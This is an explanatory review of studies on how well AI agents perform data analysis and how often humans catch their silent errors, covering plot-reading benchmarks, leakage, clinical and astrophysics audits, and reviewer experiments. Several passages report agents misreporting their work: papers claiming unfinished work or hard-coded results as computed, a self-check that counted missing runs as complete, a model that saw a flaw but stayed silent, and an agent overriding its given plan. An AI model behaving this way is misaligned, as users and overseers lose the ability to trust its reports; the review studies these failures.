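Analysts often plot data to find faults, which works only if they look at the plot. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) tested whether language models look at the plots they make. They secretly altered well-known datasets. In one, a table of car models, they subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest value, so fuel efficiency rose with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the altered data and reported that efficiency falls as horsepower rises, as it does for real cars.

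Their test, bluffbench, also includes two easier conditions. In one, the data are new but the column names suggest a pattern that isn't there. For example, hours of study and exam scores are unrelated, except that students who study 20 to 25 hours a week do extremely well. In the other, the columns have generic names that suggest no pattern. The three models scored 67% to 85% with generic names, 50% to 65% with suggestive names, and only around 10% on the altered datasets. They could evidently read plots, but their expectations about the data made them less accurate.

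These expectations were stubborn. Posit gave Claude Opus 4.5 a private notepad, extra time to reason, or a second model that described the plot in words, and none of these raised its score on the altered datasets above about 10%. When the researchers wrote the correct interpretation into the beginning of the model's reply, the model went on to contradict it. In January 2026, Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, reported that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still largely failed on altered datasets. New models then improved quickly:

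| Model | Release | Score on altered datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The last figure probably understates what Claude Fable 5 can do, because a safety filter for biology had passed almost all the items it failed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, newer models may have seen the test in their training data. Posit later tried the same trick in longer, more realistic sessions, and it no longer fooled the models there either, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

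Posit therefore built a harder test, bluffbench2, using faults that real data could contain, such as a stuck sensor, a bad join, swapped columns, mixed units, or repeated measurements of the same subject. In one item, a study site's cholesterol values are filled-in estimates, which form a perfectly straight line among the other patients' scattered points. The model does some routine work, then draws the plot. It gets a full point if it mentions the fault unprompted and half a point if it mentions it only after the user asks what the plot shows. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score, 16%.

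The models sometimes added a fitted line to the plot unprompted, and when they did, they were substantially less likely to notice the fault. A plausible explanation is that a fitted line draws attention to the overall trend and away from odd points. But the models may also have added lines more often to plots whose faults were harder to see. An experiment that added lines at random would show whether the lines themselves make faults harder to notice.

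Posit attributes the low scores to poor vision. When the researchers made the faults slightly more visible, models tended to mention them consistently, so the models seem to have missed the original faults rather than seen them and kept quiet. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, noticed the ambiguous columns but didn't report them. Better vision would help in Posit's test, but it wouldn't help an agent that leaves out a problem it has already seen. Posit expects an attentive analyst to do very well on bluffbench2, but gives no human scores for comparison.

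### Statistical tests whose assumptions fail

A statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But the p-value equals that probability only if the data satisfy the test's assumptions, and the software will usually compute one even if they don't.

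*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, which tests whether agents choose a suitable method. Its 425 tasks come from published studies and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a research question, a dataset and a description of the data, but no hint about the method. The answer key comes from a logged run of the reference analysis. The researchers also added problems, such as extreme values, to some datasets.

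In one task, the agent must determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity. A few extreme samples dominate the data. Linear regression, which is sensitive to such points, shows a highly significant relationship, while a Spearman test, which uses only the rank order of the values, shows none. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers, used linear regression anyway and reported a discovery.

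GPT-5.4 reached the same conclusion as the reference analysis on 92.9% of the easy tasks and 58.3% of the hard ones. There are only two possible conclusions, significant or not, so 58.3% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A stricter measure also requires the p-value to be close to the reference. If the reference is 0.01, anything from about 0.002 to 0.038 passes. GPT-5.4 scored 64.7% on the easy tasks and 30.5% on the hard ones by this measure, so nearly half of its correct conclusions on hard tasks had a p-value too far from the reference to pass.

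Some of these conclusions may have been right by luck, but a different p-value isn't always a mistake. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that more than one method can be defensible, and sound analyses sometimes reach opposite conclusions. In a task about seriously ill patients, the reference analysis used only 5,732 of 9,105 records after filtering and handling missing values. An agent that handled the missing values in another reasonable way could get a different p-value and fail, so the strict score probably underestimates how many analyses were sound.

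### Training an agent to choose better tests

Miao and colleagues also trained their own agent, Fisher-R1, in two sizes from small open Qwen2.5-Coder models. They generated 8,642 tasks with simulated data, for which they could compute the correct p-value. The agent first learned to imitate analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which explored the data and checked assumptions before choosing a test. It then practised on its own and was rewarded mainly for how close its p-value was to the correct one.

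On the hard tasks, the smaller model's strict score rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, and the larger model's rose from 23.7% to 33.0%. The larger model's score is slightly above GPT-5.4's 30.5%, but that lead isn't much bigger than the variation between runs.

To find out what had changed, Miao and colleagues compared one run per task from the smaller model before and after training:

| Outcome on 425 tasks | Before training | After training |
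|---|---|---|
| Correct by the strict measure | 124 | 212 |
| Operational failure | 185 | 36 |
| All other runs | 116 | 177 |

The last row is calculated from the other two and isn't in the original comparison. If an operational failure means a run without a usable answer, training increased the number of finished analyses that missed the reference from 116 to 177. Their share of all finished analyses fell only from 48% to 46%. The trained agent is more useful because it finishes far more often, but users have little more reason to trust the answers they receive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern on ELT-Bench, where it finished more tasks but also made more silent errors.

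The agent got better at choosing some tests. Its strict successes on tasks that call for a Spearman correlation rose from 7 to 42 out of 55, and its errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29 overall. Its success rate on datasets with a problem the researchers had added rose from 12.1% to 23.1%, or from about 11 to 21 of roughly 91 tasks. That is still less than half its rate on clean datasets, perhaps partly because the training data contained only 60 tasks with missing or extreme values added on purpose.

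### From trap scores to ordinary work

These weaknesses cause more wrong answers at work when such problems are more common. If one ledger in a hundred contained contradictory records and an agent always missed them, it would get about 1% of its answers wrong for this reason. If one request in three had two equally likely readings and the agent always guessed, about 17% of its answers would be wrong. Both frequencies are hypothetical, and Stoisser and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of prevalence.

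As with planted errors, the overall score depends on the mix of traps. On TrustDABench, the average score across models would be about 16% if every item had something missing and below 1% if every item had a contradiction. The actual mix depends partly on which edits were possible for each question. Trap items also usually contain a single deliberate problem in an otherwise clear task, while an agent working with real data may face several smaller problems at once, or none. To find out how often agents make errors in real work, someone has to read their complete analyses of unaltered data.

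## Expert audits of complete analyses

Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital carried out such a reading in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). They used data from an earlier study of Moorfields patients. That study's data and program were public, so the researchers could compare an agent's code and results with an existing analysis.

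### Eighteen analyses of one eye dataset

The data cover 7,802 eyes with a retinal disease and 118,255 clinic visits. One of the original questions was how long treated eyes took to reach good vision, meaning at least 70 letters on a reading chart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in three modes, from ordinary chat to largely autonomous work. It received only the goals and wrote its own statistical plan in nine runs, and received a detailed plan in another nine. A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis compared the results with the published ones and read the code wherever they differed. The original analyst confirmed the findings, and a clinician rated the written summaries.

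Seventeen of the 18 analyses finished. For the question about good vision, 12 of the 17 had the wrong number of eyes or a clearly wrong main estimate, according to a count from the study's table of runs.

The most common error was in the cohort, the group of patients that an analysis includes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs according to the table (six according to the text) included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The agent had used a strict inequality where the original program had not. For example, if a study admits patients aged 50 or over but the code selects only those older than 50, the analysis leaves out everyone aged exactly 50 without a warning.

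All six runs in the two less autonomous modes left out the same 184 eyes. Someone who repeated the analysis as a check would probably have got the same wrong number and become more confident in it. The model gave the published figure of 5,978 when the researchers asked for it in a separate session, but it never used that figure to check its own count.

The missing eyes made little difference to the main estimate, a hazard ratio. In the original analysis it was 1.43 for every five letters of vision at the start, so an eye that began five letters better reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Five of the runs with missing eyes reported 1.075 per letter, which comes to 1.44 per five letters. The same mistake could seriously distort the results of a study where the patients on the boundary are unusual.

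The detailed plan mostly fixed the cohort error: seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes. The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why. The agent often included it anyway, which a reader of the plan would have had no reason to suspect. In four of the eight runs the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, and the researchers attribute this to the injection count in at least two of them.

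One run ended in a false medical conclusion. The plan required the agent to divide each eye's follow-up into intervals, but the agent did this in Python instead of R and created too many, producing 83,088 rows compared with 35,949 in the original analysis. The model's concordance, which measures how well it ranks patients by when they reach the outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better than the sound one. In the analysis of how long eyes keep good vision, the hazard ratio was reversed, and the agent wrote that better vision at the start was "paradoxically" associated with losing good vision sooner. As in the shop example, checking the row count could have revealed the error at the first step.

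The clinician found serious problems in only two of the 17 summaries, this one and another that wrongly declared one drug superior. Eight were satisfactory throughout and seven had minor issues. The share of analyses found to be defective therefore depends heavily on whether the judge reads the code or the prose.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) measured a similar gap. Experts audited 60 analyses by 11 agents without knowing the benchmark's scores. In 40 of these, the right decision was to stop because the next step was not justified. The agents' recorded steps were correct in 17% of these cases, but the experts accepted 50% of the reports, since an agent may run an invalid calculation and then leave it out of its report. In the other 20 cases, where the right decision was to continue, the recorded steps were correct in 90%, but the experts accepted only 75% of the reports.

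Matching a published analysis also doesn't guarantee that an agent's analysis is sound, because the published one may be flawed. When the Moorfields auditors tested the original model, they found that several variables violated one of its main assumptions. The model also did not account for the links between observations from the same patient, a problem similar to the one in the drug trial that treats 200 readings as independent. The agent had reproduced these weaknesses without testing for them, and the count of 12 defective analyses does not include them. When the researchers later asked for the diagnostic tests, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs.

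### What documentation changes

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent for astrophysics. In the first part of the study, the agent had to run CAMB, a program that calculates what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like in a universe with given properties. The agent ran each of 14 tasks ten times. A scoring program checked whether it had produced a file of the right shape, whether the settings were right and how closely the resulting curve matched a reference.

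| System | Runs with a valid file | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| Agent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| Agent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The documentation raised the score from 0.15 to 0.85, a nearly sixfold increase. The paper's abstract instead compares 0.85 with a score of about 0 "without context", but that score comes from the model working alone, without agent software.

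The kind of failure also changed. The model alone mostly failed visibly, since 91% of its runs produced no valid file. The agent without documentation usually produced a valid file, but in 47% of all its runs, or about three quarters of the files it delivered, the settings were acceptable and the curve was wrong. With documentation, failures were much rarer but still mostly silent. The agent scored close to 1 on most tasks, and two tasks on which it failed without warning accounted for about 90% of the points it lost.

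In one of those two, most runs left out a setting that controls the units, and the curve was off by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a quantity that varies with scale and then averaged it into a single number. CAMB's documentation doesn't prescribe the units or the final processing for these quantities, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

For the second part, Rawat and Flek gave the agent four research problems, ran it up to five times on each, and compared its estimates with published values. They also assessed whether the results were physically plausible and whether the agent had reported any problems. The agent did not give an adequate warning in any run.

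One problem was to estimate two numbers from the distances of exploding stars: the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. The agent got the first almost exactly right. The Hubble constant cannot be estimated from these data alone, because they don't show whether a star looks faint because it is far away or because it is dim. The agent had told its software to consider values from 50 to 90. The data could not narrow that range, so the answer only reflected the range, but the agent reported it as a measurement. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 70 with an uncertainty of about 12, which looks like a real but imprecise result.

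Rawat and Flek's prompt asks for a fit with both numbers as free parameters, although they say that the agent added the Hubble constant without authorisation. The agent's fault was that it did as asked without giving a warning. TrustDABench tests for the same fault with deleted columns.

The five answers to a second problem, the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy, were worse. They differed by a factor of several hundred, and none was close to the published value. Anyone who saw two of them would have known something was wrong, whereas repeating the eye analysis would usually have revealed nothing. These research problems were chosen as stress tests, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents doing ordinary work.

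### Leakage and why accuracy scores reward it

Some errors improve the number used to judge an analysis. The best known is data leakage, which affects predictive models. An analyst normally trains a model on some of the rows and tests it on the others to estimate how well it will do on new cases. Leakage gives the model information that it won't have in real use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome being predicted that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or prepared.

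Data leakage can happen in several ways. The same patient may appear in both the training rows and the test rows. A column may contain information that isn't available at the time of the prediction, such as the length of a hospital stay when the aim is to predict deaths at admission. *EasyClassifier* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a researcher fills in blanks and rescales columns using all the rows before separating out the test rows, so the averages used in training are computed partly from the test rows.

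Suppose an agent tests a model on 100 patients, 20 of whom also appear in the training data. The model has memorised those 20 and gets them all right. It gets 56 of the other 80 right, or 70%. Its reported accuracy is therefore 76%, although it will be right only 70% of the time with new patients. A second model, tested without this leakage, scores 72%, which reflects its accuracy with new patients. An agent that keeps the model with the higher score will choose the first, even though the second is more accurate with new patients.

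The more versions an agent tries, the more likely it is to find and keep one that relies on leaked information. A benchmark's separate test set doesn't always help, because if it also has a length-of-stay column, the same mistake will raise the score there too.

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarizes a study of AI agents' work on 220 data science tasks. It reports that most solutions had at least one methodological failure, whatever the model or harness, and that leakage went together with higher reported accuracy. SnipVote's summaries are written by AI, and the two used here omit exact rates and the names of the models and judges. They are worth following up but can't support an estimate.

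*LeakBench* (2026) provides firmer evidence for the link with accuracy. It audits agents that build clinical prediction models, and those with the highest apparent scores were the same ones that failed the audit for leakage. Four language models small enough to run locally all chose at least one leaking variable, with or without pressure to be accurate. On 430,731 real hospital admissions, agents selected late laboratory results, procedures and length of stay. In one comparison on data from several hospitals, a score of 0.28 fell to 0.14 once the leak was gone. (The score measures how well a model picks out uncommon cases.)

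The same fault exists in finance, where an analysis of a past date must not use information that came out later. *BuySideFlow* (2026) ran nine agent configurations on 408 investment research tasks. Of 3,672 runs, 993 matched the answer key, but an audit of the programs found that 193 of these, about a fifth, had broken the rules on dates. The researchers then changed a single event in the data for each of the 193. The change exposed a substantial discrepancy in 111 programs and made two more crash. These programs had originally given the right answer only because the forbidden information happened not to affect it.

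Some kinds of data leakage distort results more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds by running versions with and without each leak on the same split of the data. Leaks that used the correct answers or reused test rows directly inflated performance estimates the most and the most consistently. Duplicated rows most affected random forests, which combine many decision trees, while using the test data to help choose columns had more effect on simpler methods such as logistic regression. Counting the analyses with leakage is therefore not enough to tell how many conclusions would change.

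*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested two systems that conduct whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. It reports that the systems used test data during training and favoured easier benchmarks.

### Errors of analysis and errors of reporting

A paper can also misdescribe a sound analysis. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields from quantum computing to materials science. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the study's conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

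Ten scientists proposed the research directions and said what a good follow-up would need. Claude Opus 5 turned their input into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected in 112 places. GPT-6 Astra, rather than the scientists, then graded every paper four times, with access to the code and the logs. A paper failed if it missed a single item on the integrity checklist. The strictness of that rule explains only a little of the result, because 104 papers would still have failed if meeting 90% of the items had been enough. The choice of judge matters more, since on a sample of 30 papers a different AI judge passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed six.

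The 114 papers had these defects, and many had several:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

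Only the problem with held-out data, a form of leakage, is clearly an error in the analysis. Most of the others concern how the paper describes the work, though a mismatch between paper and code can be an error in either the description or the analysis. For example, if the paper says a simulation includes a term that the code never applies, either the paper or the simulation may be wrong.

In one failure, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of settings under two conditions, but the program that launched its experiments listed the groups under only one. The agent then wrote a checking program that used the same incomplete list, so the program counted 41 of 41 runs as complete although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found overly lenient self-checking of this kind in 58.

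In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same papers to find where the wrong numbers came from. Two of them labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers, and 211 remained after they excluded settings and other figures that weren't results. They traced 158 of these to the right source and found the other 53 unsupported. The sample contains extra numbers that an automatic check had already approved, so 53 out of 211 is not an error rate for agents' papers.

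Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but referred to something else. The other six were missing from the files, but they were not necessarily invented, since an agent may calculate a figure without saving it. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992, where 1 is perfect, for its proposed quantum method, but the figure belonged to the baseline method used for comparison. Another paper reported a running time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier of 1.57.

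These errors require different checks. Tracing a number to its source would expose the misplaced fidelity but not the lost 184 eyes, because the agent accurately copied the wrong count from its own output. In the eye study, the summaries matched the logs in nearly every run, and the main errors were in the code. Integrity audits can deliberately exclude such errors. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, tells reviewers to treat only deception and contradictions of the record as violations and to class ordinary weaknesses of method separately, so an unsuitable statistical test would not count as a violation if it were described honestly.

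### A record from a system in use

*When Errors Become Narratives* documents 22 failures in a personal assistant system in daily use, which stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. Audits of test runs can't show how long an error survives once people rely on the output. Data analysis is only a small part of the system's work, and Wei Wu, who wrote the paper, also designed, owns and runs the system.

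In one case, a fault saved a web server's error page to a file meant for news. A language model treated the error messages as news and wrote an analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All the automated tests had passed, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine report.

The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, which compare its state with written rules. Wu examined 15 of the failures and found that the governance checks had prevented none of them. After the operators added rules based on what went wrong, the checks could block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again. People noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output.

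The figure of zero underestimates the checks, because Wu included only failures that had reached the user's system and so left out any that a check had stopped earlier. The 87% has the opposite bias, since the rules were tested on the same cases that inspired them. It is good evidence that a check can stop a known error from returning, but not of how well the checks handle new errors.

### Selection and the missing human comparison

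How the researchers chose their cases also affects the other rates. The Moorfields data had already been cleaned, which removed a stage where errors can arise. Rawat and Flek picked research problems with known pitfalls, and Lee and colleagues picked questions that nobody had yet answered. An agent that totals last quarter's orders faces easier work, though perhaps messier data, so the share of defective analyses in these studies can't serve as an estimate for a typical office.

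None of these three studies had human analysts do the same tasks, so they can't establish whether agents make more errors than people. People do make the same kinds of errors. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields, which identified 329 papers affected by errors, and leakage appeared in every field. They call that count a lower bound. It can't be used to estimate the share of papers affected, because the reviews did not draw on a common sample.

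For reporting errors, Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other figures in a psychology paper. It checked roughly 250,000 p-values from papers published between 1985 and 2013 and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. A larger share of the AI-written papers failed (114 of 135), but the integrity checklists covered far more than p-values and the judge could read every log, a level of scrutiny that few human authors' work has received.

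A fair comparison would give people and agents the same data, question and time, and would hide from the judges who did each analysis. It would also need a standard that doesn't assume the human analysis is right. The reference program in the eye study came from a paper in a medical journal, and the auditors found its untested assumptions only because they had set out to examine an agent.

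## Experiments on human reviewers

The auditor of the eye study had a published analysis and the code. A manager who receives an agent's report usually has no reference result and often can't read the code. Experiments on human reviewers test how many errors people find in the manager's position, and how many they find when they have more to work with.

### Readers who see only an explanation

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly to make decisions, but none had worked in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, had written and run the code and then explained its methods and results. Participants saw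 only the explanation, which the researchers had corrected wherever it did not match the code. Participants therefore had a better chance of catching errors than someone reading an unedited report.

A highlighted note with every analysis also warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

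A reviewer could spot several of the flaws without using statistics. One task was to find out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the model tested only $1,000. When it had to find the best value for everything that drives sales, it included the competition's online impressions, which the company doesn't control. It explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. In another analysis, it reported a mean squared error of about 134 million for its sales forecast, which means little to most readers. The square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so a reader could have compared it with an ordinary week's sales.

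Five of the ten participants noticed the problem with the price. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and many were caught by only one person. All ten participants missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead to an unsound decision. Nobody objected when the model searched for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had already tried, although spending more was an obvious option.

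Participants named 79 flaws, about one for each analysis they read. Most concerned technical content, so a lack of training did not stop people from criticising methods. Some of the criticism was mistaken. For example, one manager wanted to use more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice. An overall detection rate is not available because the list of flaws combined those the researchers found with those the participants raised, and nobody knows how many both groups missed.

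Omissions were the hardest to catch. Most participants didn't notice that the analysis left out the holidays, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. One task was to create new variables that might help predict sales, and nobody named a variable that the model should have added. A reader needs an independent idea of what the analysis should contain to spot an omission, whereas doubting what is on the page is enough to spot a wrong statement. AI reviewers also have difficulty with omissions. In Litvak's experiment, all seven planted errors that no system caught were deletions.

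Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlook a decision when it is buried in a paragraph, or when they can't think of an alternative to it. They tested both ideas with 18 new participants and a new set of AI analyses, each laid out in separate steps. Half of the analyses that a participant saw also listed two alternatives for every step, such as other ways of measuring a forecast's error. The results for the single tested price were:

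| Version of the explanation | Readers who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps may well help, but the groups are too small to be sure. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 5 of 10 against 8 of 9 about one time in seven, and the same is true of 8 of 9 against 4 of 9. In the first comparison, the AI analyses differed as well as the layout. Readers who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but readers who saw only the steps did better on three others. The additional flaws were mostly unrelated to the alternatives listed, which some participants found too technical. Listing alternatives might make people think harder in general or just give them more to read.

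An AI explanation can also make errors harder to find. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people checking data that an AI has extracted from documents: the full source text, the relevant passage, and an explanation by a language model. People given explanations could judge quickly, but they relied on the AI too much and were less likely to detect its errors. Checking an extracted value is simpler than checking an analysis, because the right answer is somewhere in the document. The result still matters for data analysis, since managers often read only the explanation.

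### Professionals who supervise the agent

People who direct an agent themselves see much more of its work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 employees of a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. Each had 30 minutes with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, who normally get several days for it. The data did not record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

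Without guidance, the agent's analysis is circular. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than ten hours a week in the evenings as "leaving", then trains a model to predict that label from several columns, including evening work. This is a form of data leakage, and it makes the model appear extremely accurate when it has learned only the ten-hour rule and nothing about who leaves.

Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this leak. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it. This is partly a selection effect, since anyone who had noticed the leak would probably have removed it. It is fairer to count all 20 participants, of whom only two, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. Ma and colleagues had picked a task on which the agent reliably makes this mistake, so 11 out of 15 is a poor guide to how often leakage occurs in ordinary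 work. Still, a suspiciously high accuracy score didn't prompt most people to check how the label had been made.

Some participants asked the AI to check the work. One had several agents criticise each other, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text), but neither caught the leak. Asking about the requirements was unlikely to reveal it, because a model with a leak can meet every listed requirement.

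Participants then reviewed two documents without AI, again with 30 minutes in total. One was a plan for analysing how employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the other was a finished notebook on the same subject. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects, five of them in both documents and three only in the notebook. For six of these defects, the table shows how many of the 20 participants raised each one.

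| Planted defect | In the plan | In the notebook | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who never used Copilot removed from the data | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Only one measure of use | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Results broken down only by organisation | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Arbitrary correlation threshold treated as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Bar chart of correlations as the main chart for managers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Lack of any relationship never stated | not present | 0 | 0 |

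The first five defects are visible in the text, and participants caught them in 51 of 100 possible cases. In the notebook alone, they caught only 28 of 100. A finished analysis may be harder to criticise than a plan, but participants might also have been tired by then, or have seen no need to repeat an objection.

Readers had to compare the text with the numbers to catch the last defect. The notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, but the text below explained what a negative correlation would mean instead of concluding that the data showed no relationship. All 20 participants missed this. The true detection rate could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate a group of 20 would all miss the defect about 5% of the time. Hardly anyone caught the other two defects that required checking a claim against its evidence. In one, the software had stretched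 a chart's axis so that three correlations near zero looked very different from each other.

Not all of the planted defects are silent errors. For example, a manager might want results broken down only by organisation. Removing the employees who never used Copilot is closer to the errors that agents make. It deletes 519 of 10,500 rows without warning, which makes it impossible to calculate what share of employees use the tool. Fourteen people objected to this at some point, but only five did so when reviewing the notebook, the form in which an agent would deliver its work. A single researcher decided which objections counted, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

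In everyday work, people may not look at the intermediate steps. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed seven data scientists who regularly use AI tools. Several complained that they can't tell where something went wrong because the tools produce so much output. Three tended not to inspect the intermediate steps unless a result looked incorrect. They can't catch a silent error this way, because its result looks right.

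Chen and colleagues built a system that divides an agent's log into stages, summarises each at several levels of detail and flags suspicious steps. In an experiment with 15 people, those who used it finished their tasks in an average of 17 minutes, 35% faster than one comparison group and 9% faster than another, and felt more confident about the results. Neither speed nor confidence is evidence that they found more errors. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who trusted AI more were considerably more confident in their output, but graders did not rate their notebooks higher.

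### Teams with the code, the data and seven hours

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with three members. The researchers ranged from master's students to professors, and all could use the statistics program Stata or R. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further tests of the findings.

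Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In a third group, ChatGPT led the work. Members of those teams had to pass everything through it and were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

The organisers chose 12 studies containing errors that they knew about but had not yet published, so ChatGPT could not have read about them. The errors were real mistakes by the original researchers rather than ones invented for the experiment. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), describes several. A study of terrorism used a dataset that covered only members of the European Union. For the years before a country joined, the researchers entered zero attacks instead of marking the figure as missing. In a study of housing discrimination, the variable for people of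 colour was zero both for people recorded as white and for those recorded as "other". Another error was a many-to-many merge that should have been many-to-one, which duplicated records without causing the program to fail.

| | Humans alone | Humans with ChatGPT | ChatGPT in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
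| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Share of known errors found (calculated) | 22% | 18% | 7% |

Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could in principle affect the paper's claims. They don't list the shares in the last row directly, but they report that teams missed an average of 84.6% of the known errors. After adjustment for differences such as software and academic level, teams with ChatGPT missed 4.2 percentage points more than human-only teams, and teams led by ChatGPT missed 15.1 points more. These figures imply that human-only teams missed about 78%.

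Teams of researchers with the code, the data and most of a day found only about a fifth of the errors that the organisers knew about. Professionals caught 51% of the visible defects in the Copilot documents, but they weren't necessarily better reviewers, because the errors in the published papers were probably harder to find. Authors and journal reviewers had already checked those papers and had probably removed the obvious errors. An agent's first draft hasn't had those checks, so it may contain more errors that are easy to spot.

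Effort may also have been a factor. Every participant became a co-author of the paper regardless of how well their team did, and teams could leave early if they thought they had finished. Teams without AI took an average of 82 minutes to reproduce the results, which left more than five hours for everything else. Those that found a major error found their first one after an average of 110 minutes.

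The gap between teams without AI and teams with ChatGPT is less certain than it looks from the averages. After adjustment, teams without AI found about one more major error (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). But the difference in the share of known errors found is small, and the data are compatible with no difference. The two measures may differ because teams also reported errors that were not on the organisers' list. A few very successful teams also account for much of the average, and teams without AI that worked in Stata found more major errors than any other group. Teams with ChatGPT and teams without AI did almost equally well at finding errors in data preparation, a category that includes bad merges.

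The counts also depend on how the organisers classified what the teams reported. The earlier version gives different figures for the same 103 teams. Its figures for major errors, 1.36, 0.63 and 0.23, put the groups in the same order as in the published version. For minor errors, however, teams without AI found the most in the earlier version, averaging 1.42 compared with 0.94 for teams with ChatGPT, and the published version reverses that order. The result for minor errors is therefore too unstable to rely on.

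The events in this experiment took place between February and November 2024, and the teams with AI used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window. Current agents can open the files, run the code and fix their own crashes, so the 37% reproduction rate and the 0.23 major errors don't show what AI reviewers can do today, though the result for teams without AI is much less dated.

### Why people miss errors

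The usual explanations for missed errors are that reviewers trust the AI too much, have too little time, can't see the steps of the analysis or lack the expertise. The experiments provide some evidence on each explanation, but most of it is indirect.

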